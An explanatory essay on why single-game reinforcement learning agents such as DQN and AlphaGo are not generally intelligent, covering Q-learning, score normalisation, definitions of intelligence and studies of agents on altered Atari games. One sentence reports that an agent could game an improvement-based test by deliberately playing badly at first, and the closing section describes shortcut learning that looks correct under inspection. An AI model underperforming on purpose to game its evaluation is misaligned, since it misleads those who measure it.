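# Why mastering one game does not make a reinforcement learning agent generally intelligent, and what learning many games requires

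## How a reinforcement learning agent learns one game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program learns in a neural network with many layers. The method is best known for its results in games. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, and related methods produced strong results in poker and StarCraft. However, such a program can usually play only the game it trained on.

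Games suit reinforcement learning because the score supplies the reward and software can easily replay a game millions of times. Much of the research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs more than 50 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017) describes this platform as the main testing ground for the first systems that learned from raw screen images.

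### The basic terms

A reinforcement learning agent is a learner that acts on an environment, in this case a game. At any moment the game is in some state, such as a position on a Go board. The agent takes an action, such as a move or a push of the joystick, the game enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In an Atari game the reward is the change in score. In chess or Go it is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and learning means improving that rule.

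A good move may earn nothing for a long time, so the agent cannot judge actions by their immediate reward. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, sets the discount to 1 for chess and Go, where a win is worth the same no matter when it comes.

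The last term is the action value, written Q(s, a). It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that had the correct action values for the best possible play could play optimally just by choosing the action with the highest value in every state. However, the agent is not given these values.

### One update, with numbers

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one step at a time. After each action the agent applies this rule:

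new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value)

Suppose the agent's current estimate for "move left" in some state is 2. It moves left and receives a reward of 1. In the state where it lands, the best available action has an estimated value of 4. With a discount of 0.9, this step suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for moving left, which is 2.6 more than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 4.6, to 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26. It moves only part of the way because the result of one step may be luck and the 4 is itself an estimate. If the same step happens again and nothing else has changed, the estimate rises to 2.494, and further repetitions bring it closer to 4.6.

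When the value estimates for one state rise, the estimates for the state just before it rise too, even if that state offered no reward, because their updates include the best next value. After enough play, a reward at the end of a long sequence affects the estimated values of the moves that began it.

The agent must also try actions that look poor, or it will never correct the low estimates that are wrong. Agents commonly take a random action in a fixed fraction of cases, say one in ten, and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Plaat notes that Q-learning provably arrives at the correct values if the agent keeps its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough.

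### A network in place of the table

A table is unworkable for a video game. Even if each pixel on an 84-by-84 screen could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible pictures, a number with more than 2,100 digits. The agent will rarely see the same picture twice, so it needs a way to apply what it learned from one screen to similar ones.

The agent can use a neural network to estimate values from the game screen. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The network uses the same weights for every screen, so correcting the values for one screen also changes the values for similar screens. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined Q-learning with such a network and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN.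 They tested it on seven Atari games, and it outscored all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three.

DQN takes the screen as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey. The network receives the last four frames together because a single frame of Pong, for instance, shows the ball's position but not its direction. It outputs an estimated value for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions the game allows, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Training compares the network's estimate with the same target as in the worked example (reward plus discounted best next value) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. The reward is always +1, −1 or 0, however large the change in score. The same learning rate can therefore be used for every game, but the agent cannot tell a large gain from a small one.

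In earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks, the estimates often diverged instead of settling. This happened partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the agent's own behaviour determines what it trains on. An agent that currently prefers moving left, for example, will mostly gather experience from the left of the screen. DQN therefore stores the most recent million steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance fell severely when the DeepMind team disabled the replay memory.

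The enlarged version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 also used a target network. Without one, the target in each update depends on the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so every change to the weights also changes the target. DQN instead computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps.

Neither measure stopped the update from overestimating values. The update always uses the highest of several estimates, and the highest is disproportionately likely to be one that is too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculated the effect for a simple case in which m actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about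 0.9 for eighteen. They found overestimates in all 49 games they examined. To correct this, they had one network choose the best next action and the other estimate its value. This change alone raised scores substantially on several games.

### Forty-nine games, forty-nine networks

For its 2015 DQN results, DeepMind used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings on 49 Atari games, but reset the weights to random values before training on each game. Nothing the network had learned in Breakout was available when training on Pong began, so the outcome was 49 single-game agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) incorrectly describes DQN as a single network that DeepMind trained to play all 49. The wording of the original work may have encouraged this misreading, since the 2013 paper gives its goal as "a single neural network agent" that learns as many games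 as possible.

Daley and Amato (2021) repeated the experiment on cheaper machines. In *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, they put the amount of play each agent needed at 200 million frames per game. That is about 38 days of continuous play for one game and 5.2 years for the whole set.

### Scores against a human

A score of 400 is superb in Breakout and negligible in Video Pinball, so researchers convert raw scores to a common scale:

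human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the reference human, a professional games tester in DeepMind's case, is 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's scaled score is 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long sequence of correct moves to earn the first reward, DQN scored no points, which is 0% on this scale.

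DeepMind counted a score of 75% or higher as human-level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games. In six of those 29, it still scored lower than the human.

A few very high scores can raise an agent's mean over many games well above its typical score. Suppose an agent scores 20% in nine games and 2,000% in a tenth. Its mean is 218%, which makes it look twice as good as a person, but its median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is 20%. DQN's scores are skewed in the same way, though less severely. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a mean of 241% and a median of 93.5%. Three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) account for nearly half of the sum used to calculate that mean, and without them the mean would be about 136%.

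Video Pinball shows how such outliers arise. Random play earns 16,257 points there and the human earned 17,298, a gap of only about a thousand points, so DQN's 42,684 points become a normalized score of 2,539%. When Daley and Amato ran their own version of DQN, it reached 10,848% on this game. That difference alone would raise the mean over all 49 games by about 170 percentage points, though it is almost no evidence of how well the method works in general. Outliers affect the median less, but it can be 93.5% even when the agent fails completely in Montezuma's Revenge.

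The human reference scores also differ between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises scores in this way and, like van Hasselt and colleagues, credits its reference values to the DQN work, but its human score for Boxing is 12.1 where theirs is 4.3. DQN's result in Boxing is 1,708% by the older figure and would be about 598% by the newer. Test conditions also affect the scores. DQN's median was 47.5% when play began from positions taken from a human expert's games and ran for up to 30 minutes, instead of beginning at the usual start and running for five. It seems best to treat normalised scores as a rough guide and to look at individual games wherever a paper lists them.

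### What "plays many games" can mean

People often say that DQN plays 49 games. This can describe three quite different achievements, and much of the disagreement about general game-playing comes from confusing them.

Algorithm reuse means training the same learning algorithm, with the same settings, from scratch on each game, which produces a separate network for each. DQN is the standard example. Success across games is evidence that the algorithm is not tied to one game, but not that skill in one game helps with another, because each network is trained on only one game.

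A shared policy is a single set of network weights that plays several games, all of them included in its training. One example is the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which was trained on recorded play from 41 Atari games. Such a network must at least hold many skills and apply the right one to the current screen, but it may still have no useful skills for a game it wasn't trained on.

In unseen-game learning, an agent gets better through its own play at a game that was not in its training. Twin, a 2026 system, attempts this by writing a small program that represents its current guess at the rules, checking the program against what has happened in the game so far, and using it to plan. To test for this ability, researchers need held-out games, which they deliberately leave out of training. Unseen-game learning differs from zero-shot play, which means playing such a game well with no practice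 or further training on it.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a September 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, similarly treats strength within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. It places DQN among systems that train anew for each game. Its category for adaptation to new games is broader than unseen-game learning because it includes systems that receive demonstrations or written rules. This difference matters when comparing results, because an agent that has been given the rules has much less to learn.

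AlphaGo won at Go, a game long regarded as a test of human intelligence, when many experts had thought such a win was still ten years away. The victory involved only one game, so it did not involve reusing an algorithm across games. Justesen and colleagues argued in 2017 that solving a single problem does not make an agent intelligent.

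## The argument from one game to general intelligence, premise by premise

Justesen and colleagues begin their list of open problems in game-playing AI by arguing that nobody would attribute general intelligence to AlphaGo or to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Neither can play even checkers without retraining, and neither can make coffee or tie shoelaces. To become generally intelligent, an agent must therefore train on many different tasks. Video games could supply these tasks because so many of them have similar controls and scoring.

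The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is breadth of ability, or the capacity to acquire new skills, and not skill at one task.
2. A single-game agent has only the skill.
3. General ability requires training on many tasks.
4. Games are a good supply of such tasks.

The first two premises are enough to show that a single-game agent lacks general intelligence. The last two concern how to build an agent that has it, so a reader can accept that AlphaGo lacks general intelligence and still doubt that training on many games is the right approach.

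Justesen and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of machine intelligence, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), to support the need to train on many tasks. They cite a test that Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) to support the value of games. Togelius also co-wrote the survey. Both cited works are about measuring intelligence, and neither explains how an agent acquires it. A doctor might measure a patient's fitness with ten exercises, but it doesn't follow that the patient must practise all ten to get fit. The claim about training therefore needs separate support.

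### Intelligence as breadth

Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 earlier definitions into one, which describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

universal intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

An environment is anything that receives actions and returns observations and rewards, so every game is one. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit description has 1/2,048.

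Environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Their example is the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

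By this measure Deep Blue rates very low. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. They rate this learner above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. They argue for this ranking without calculating either score, since no program can compute K in general.

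To see how much depends on the weights, suppose there are only three games, A, B and C, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The last column of the table divides the same total weight equally among them.

| Agent | Scores in A, B, C | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Specialist in C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
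| Good generalist | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mediocre generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With the first set of weights, a generalist must score above 4/7, or about 0.57, to beat the specialist in A, so the good generalist wins and the mediocre one loses. To beat the specialist in C, a generalist only has to score above 1/7. With equal weights, both generalists beat both specialists. The formula therefore does not guarantee that breadth beats specialisation. Deep Blue rates low because Legg and Hutter give little weight to the one game it plays.

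The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable language. However, a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In a language with a built-in instruction for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would do well. Real languages for describing games also differ a good deal. Schaul and colleagues report that defining tic-tac-toe takes two pages in one such language and six lines in another, which was designed for board games.

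The formula gives the most weight to the games that demand the least, which may also seem odd. Schaul and colleagues reply that complex games are far more numerous, so their combined weight is still substantial, and that a general agent should be able to do simple things. They doubt that a mathematical genius who can't tie a shoelace is generally intelligent. If every agent masters the simple games, the harder ones decide the ranking. These are fair reasons to give simple games some weight, but they don't show that the formula's particular weights are the right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

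There is also the practical problem that nobody can calculate the result exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a test from the definition. Schaul and colleagues propose testing agents on a random sample of games instead, with simpler games more likely to be chosen. They replace K with the length of the game's actual description plus the logarithm of its running time, so slow games also get less weight.

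### Intelligence as learning

The formula scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it acquired the ability. If an engineer built the solutions to a million environments into one agent, that agent would outscore another that had to discover the same solutions, because the second would lose reward while it learned.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at a known task. A developer can raise that skill as far as desired by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and neither makes the system better at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two agents with the same built-in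 knowledge both reach a human-normalised score of 80% on a new game, one after two hours of play and the other after 200. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, even though both are equally skilled at the game.

Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Human intelligence is similarly limited in range to physical fitness, which covers running, swimming and climbing but not survival on Venus. Chollet argues that a test of general intelligence must specify the range of tasks it covers, and that the only range we can sensibly assess at present is the one that matters to humans.

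The choice between the two views is partly a choice of time scale. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. Schaul and colleagues try to accommodate both views by dividing each test into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Only the evaluation phase counts toward the score, and the agent decides when to switch to it. They considered rewarding improvement directly, but an agent could cheat by deliberately playing badly at first.

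Neither definition is generally accepted. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially satisfy it, while one based on skill acquisition may be so closely tied to a particular kind of puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles.

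The first premise holds under both definitions, since a system that can do one thing and learn nothing else scores badly on each (given reasonable weights). The definitions differ on what counts as progress. A shared policy that plays 41 games should rate higher on Legg and Hutter's measure than an agent that plays one, because it has more breadth. On Chollet's measure, playing 41 games is not evidence of intelligence until we know how much practice the games took and how quickly the agent can learn a new one.

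### A perfect chess player that knows nothing else

The second premise is that a single-game agent has only the skill. The clearest example would be a perfect lookup table for chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon considered a machine that plays from a dictionary listing the best move in every possible position. There are about 10⁴³ positions, according to Wikipedia's *Solving chess*, so nobody will ever build the complete dictionary, but parts of it exist. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, reports complete tables for endings with three to five pieces, and for some six-piece endings with about 7.75 billion positions each.

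Suppose someone did finish the table. It would never make a mistake, and no opponent could do better than draw against it from a drawn position. But it would contain nothing about checkers, and playing more games would not improve it at anything. A system can therefore play a game perfectly without being able to learn. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about conversation in 1981, when he imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a vast table.

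The example sounds strange because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. No one is born knowing chess, as Chollet notes, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in some other way.

One objection is that no real agent resembles the table. A network with a few million weights can't store 10⁴³ positions, so if it plays well it must have found regularities that also hold in positions it has never seen. Chollet answers with a much smaller table that, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one it has stored and takes the action recorded there. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would generalise only to situations close to the stored ones, and more data would not change that. Chollet thought in 2019 that deep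 networks worked in much the same way. The objection does show that a compact network that plays well has learned regularities the complete table lacks, but only within the game it trained on. Researchers have tested how far such learning generalises by making small changes to games that agents had mastered.

Another reply is that the critic is judging the trained network rather than the algorithm that trained it. Justesen and colleagues say that AlphaGo can't play checkers "without re-training", which leaves open that the same learning method could produce a checkers player. Under Chollet's own definitions, the procedure that builds and trains networks is the "intelligent system", and the finished network for one game is a "skill program" that the system has produced. On this account, the second premise is true of the network that plays Breakout, but we can infer little from it about DQN,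 the algorithm that trained the network. DQN's reuse on 49 Atari games is a form of breadth, but it learned inefficiently, using about 38 days of play per game.

It is also hard to say how much of the breadth comes from the algorithm and how much from its designers. Herbert Roitblat raises this problem in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and shogi with one algorithm. Its designers supplied the rules and the search method, so AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that stacking stones in a pile is not a move. They also supplied a network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. Roitblat sees no evidence that AlphaZero could learn Monopoly, which doesn't fit that form.

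*AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) describes a similar case in a car-racing competition. In the first years, the leading entries used evolution to train a neural network to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries used hand-written rules for this and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. The driving improved mainly because people had worked out more about that particular game.

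The second premise seems to hold for trained networks. Whether it holds for the algorithms that train them depends on how many kinds of game the algorithms can learn, how much practice they need, and how much people must redesign for each new kind.

### Whether one rich world would be enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) is a well-known paper that challenges the third premise. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and that a sufficiently rich environment would demand all of these abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists them as knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises its survival time must recognise food, remember where it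 hid nuts and deal with rivals, all as part of the same goal.

Silver and colleagues treat generalisation in the same way. An agent in one complex world will constantly meet situations that differ from its past experience, so it has to generalise to keep collecting reward. If they are right, an agent could become generally intelligent by pursuing one goal in one world, without a collection of tasks.

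This proposal is easy to confuse with Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for that to be true. Even if every goal met them, whether pursuing reward produces intelligence would still be an open question.

Roitblat considers the newer proposal circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that ability by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours already available. For example, a mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would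 be.

Sutton partly answers the second point when he discusses the paper in an interview in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He holds that reward is enough to specify the problem an intelligent agent must solve, but does not claim that it supplies the method. For example, an agent needs a model of its world, and pursuing reward drives it to build one. This makes the proposal easier to defend but less useful as a guide to training, because it no longer implies that any known algorithm would develop general intelligence in a rich world.

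Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single numerical reward could produce some of the listed abilities, including knowledge and imitation. They mainly doubt that it could prepare an agent for new tasks, because an agent that has only ever seen one number has no basis for adapting when the goal changes. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for speed and one for safety, but receives only the total. If its owner later decides that only safety matters, the robot has no separate record of which actions were safe. If it had received the two numbers separately, it could have learned about both and switched almost at once.

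Adding up scores for different goals can also rule out good compromises. Say the robot can choose between three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. An owner who cares about the worse of the two scores would choose the third route. But no weighted sum ranks it first, because if the weights add up to 1, the third route always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5. A single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and colleagues argued, but some preferences, like this owner's, are not weighted combinations.

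*Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence, arguing that it has proved powerful only in a limited class of applications. That seems too strong an answer to the question here, since success in few applications so far does not show that an agent would fail to become generally intelligent in a richer world. However, the case for one rich world was an argument about what such a world would require of an agent, and it included no experiment in which an agent became generally intelligent in one.

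### What counts as one game

Whether one world can replace many tasks depends on how we count tasks. Suppose a building contains a chess board and 49 Atari machines. An agent can walk from one to another, and its reward is the total number of points it earns. This is a single environment with a single reward, but it contains 50 games.

The formal definitions do not settle whether the agent has one task or 50. The building is an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, just as chess is. For Chollet, a task consists of a hidden state, a way to generate situations from it, a scoring rule, and a rule for updating the state. The whole building could count as one such task, with the hidden state recording which machine the agent is standing at. This ambiguity affects any claim about how many tasks an agent must train on. It does not affect universal intelligence, because its sum already includes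 every computable environment, with the games both separate and combined.

The building also shows a weakness in the argument for one rich world. A win at chess is worth one point, while random play in Video Pinball earns more than 16,000. An agent that maximises its total will go to the machine that gives the most points and stay there, so it needs to learn only one of the 50 games. A natural world might be similar, if an animal can do well on one reliable source of food.

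To prevent this, the designer could put every game on the human-normalised scale and cap each score at 100%. Perfect pinball would then be worth only 2% of the maximum, and the agent would have to learn the other games to get the rest. But this amounts to giving the agent 50 tasks in one environment. The third premise therefore seems defensible only as the claim that an agent needs training varied enough that it can't do well with a narrow set of skills, whether that training comes as many games or as one world.

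### Necessary and sufficient

Justesen and colleagues claim that training on many tasks is necessary for general ability, not that it is sufficient. It isn't sufficient, because an agent could play all 50 games perfectly by using a separate lookup table for each and still be unable to play a 51st. A network trained on 50 games might be closer to that agent than to a general player, and we couldn't tell which from its scores on those games. Chollet makes this criticism of tests that consist of many tasks known in advance, because developers can prepare for every one of them. Testing on new levels of a familiar game is only slightly better, since the new levels come from the same source as the old.

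The claim that many tasks are necessary also has a theoretical counterexample, an ideal agent called AIXI that Hutter described. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence by definition, and it needs no training before its first game. Its general ability comes entirely from a built-in assumption about which worlds are likely. No computer can run AIXI, but Schaul and colleagues mention a workable approximation that learned to play several simple mazes and games reasonably well, including tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man.

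People also start with built-in assumptions. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants already expect the world to contain solid objects that persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers of things, and distances and directions. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that, averaged over every possible problem, no method of searching for solutions does better than any other, so a learner can only do well on some problems by being suited to them.

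An agent can therefore get suitable assumptions from its designers, from something like evolution, or from its own training. A network with random initial weights starts with few, so it must get most of them from training. Varied training seems the most promising source, because it would remove assumptions that help in only one game. This is a reason to expect the third premise to hold for agents like DQN, but it doesn't prove the premise for every possible agent or show how many games would be enough.

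Language models appear to be an exception, since their basic training consists of a single task, predicting the next word of a text. By Chollet's formal definition this could be one task, because the same model predicts every text under the same scoring rule. But it seems more informative to call it one objective with many demands, much like the building with 50 games, because what it takes to predict well varies with the text. To predict the next word in the record of a chess game, a model must distinguish likely moves from unlikely ones. After "17 times 24 is", it needs the product, and in the last chapter of a detective story it may need to identify the culprit.

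The agent in the building can choose where to spend its time and ignore 49 games, whereas a language model can't choose its training text, and every passage counts toward its score. The model can still do poorly on rare subjects, because they have little effect on the average, but it can't collect the full reward from one subject. Next-word prediction on varied text is therefore poor evidence that a narrow task can produce general ability. If anything, it supports the version of the third premise that concerns variety. Whether reading helps an agent play games is a separate question, which researchers have tested with agents built on language models.

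### Games as a supply of tasks

Schaul and colleagues give many reasons to use games. A game's score supplies a reward and usually distinguishes poor, average and excellent players. Designers make games for people to learn by playing, so difficulty tends to rise gradually. Software can play Super Mario Bros. a couple of hundred times per second. Games are also more varied than most other tests. Togelius notes that Super Mario Bros. requires quick reactions, planning and some grasp of how objects move, that StarCraft adds incomplete information, and that Civilization requires very long-term planning.

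Most of these reasons apply to training as well as testing, but the reply to one objection applies only to testing. The objection is that most randomly generated games would be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that this hardly affects a test, because all competent agents will solve the trivial games and all will fail the impossible ones. But in training, such games waste practice. An agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, as happened to DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

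A more serious objection is that games share conventions that the world lacks. In nearly every game, someone has already decided what counts as success, listed the possible actions and made sure the goal is achievable, and the player can usually start again after a failure. Someone making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen gets no running score and can't restart after breaking the pot. Justesen and colleagues count the common interface and reward among the advantages of video games, and in practice they are, since one network can play many games only if it can read their screens and use their controls. But an agent that trains only on games may come to depend on those conventions.

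The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised this objection to DeepMind's results on 49 Atari games. In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, he grants that the system was not tuned to each game, but argues that its designers could still tune it to games of that type. DQN's settings partly support this. Its small grey screen, joystick actions and four frames of memory suit Atari games in general but would suit few other problems. Goertzel thinks the real test is whether a system can learn to deal with new domains, not just new games within a familiar one. Roitblat similarly holds that general intelligence depends on how many types of problem a system can solve, and that a program able to switch between Go, chess, checkers and shogi would still be solving only one type.

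Schaul and colleagues concede that the charge of narrowness has some substance. They answer that the narrowness depends on the language used to describe the games, and that a language that included a 3D game engine could describe worlds where an agent must see, move and find its way around. This would remove some of the conventions but leave others, because their proposal requires that every game end after a finite number of steps, that its score have an upper limit, and that someone specify the reward in advance. They propose to measure "general game intelligence", a more modest claim than the one Justesen and colleagues later made for training on games.

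## What trained agents do when their game is altered

Researchers can test what a single-game agent has learned by changing a detail of its game and letting it play without further training. If the agent has learned the game roughly as a person understands it, changing a colour should make little difference, and making the game easier should raise its score.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most of the changes make a game easier or affect only its appearance. Added difficulty could explain why an agent fails at a harder version of a game, but not why it fails at an easier one.

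The agents came from six learning methods, and nearly all were trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames. The table shows three methods: DQN; PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating action values; and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once and uses a more complex network. The comparison group was 128 non-professional players recruited online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Each cell gives the average score before and after the change, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of results.

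| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent freezes while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still and in line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
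| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, crossing became trivial and people doubled their score, but DQN scored nothing. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, a change of colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the score of about 1,476 that random play earns in that version.

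The agents handled some alterations well. DQN's score in Star Gunner roughly quadrupled when some of the flying enemies held still, and PPO did as well as before in Breakout when only the bricks turned red. IMPALA coped with the altered Freeway and Pong, though its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and updating its network may explain its better results, but they did not test this.

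People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell in Ms. Pac-Man and, slightly, in Bank Heist, where the change added two police cars that constantly chase the player. Every agent that played from raw pixels scored 0 in that version of Bank Heist, but the change is hard to call a simplification.

### How much the comparison with people shows

The study compares changes in score, not final scores. It subtracts the random score from each result and then calculates

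change = (altered result − original result) / original result

Random play loses Pong by about 20.6 points. When the game was altered, DQN's margin over random play fell 86%, from 39.6 to 5.6 points, while people's margin rose 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4. People still finished only about three points ahead of DQN. In Space Invaders, DQN lost most of its score but still beat the human average. The results show that the agents' skill often depended on details that hardly mattered to people, but not that people generally play altered games better than trained agents.

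Some of the human improvement may also come from practice, since everyone played the altered version last and could keep learning during it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The human averages are also imprecise because only eight or nine people played each game. The 95% interval for the easier Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306. Neither problem explains why an agent's score would fall from thousands of points to almost none in an easier game.

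### How a shortcut can pass for the intended skill

Pong gives the clearest explanation. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the height of its paddle closely follows the height of the ball. An agent could return the ball by following either of two rules:

- Move to the height of the ball.
- Move to the height of the opponent's paddle.

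Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 60. Following the ball and following the paddle both send the agent to 60, and both earn the point. If the two rules produce the same moves throughout training, they earn the same total reward. The learning algorithm works only from screens, actions and rewards, so nothing in its data favours watching the ball. The agent may learn one rule rather than the other for an incidental reason, such as the opponent's paddle being larger than the ball and perhaps easier to detect on a small grey screen.

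If the opponent returns the ball from height 60 and freezes there while the ball travels to height 20, an agent that watches the ball moves to 20 and returns it, but one that watches the opponent's paddle stays at 60 and misses. The freeze should make the game easier for an agent that watches the ball, because it leaves the opponent out of position for the next shot. The large losses of DQN and PPO therefore suggest that they relied heavily on the opponent's paddle.

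Researchers call this shortcut learning. If a shortcut earns full reward on every training level, nothing in training separates it from the intended rule. More practice of the same kind doesn't help, because it only adds cases where the two agree. High scores don't reveal the problem, and inspecting the network may not either. Blüml and colleagues describe maps of the screen regions that most affected a Pong agent's choices. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would think the agent was tracking the ball.

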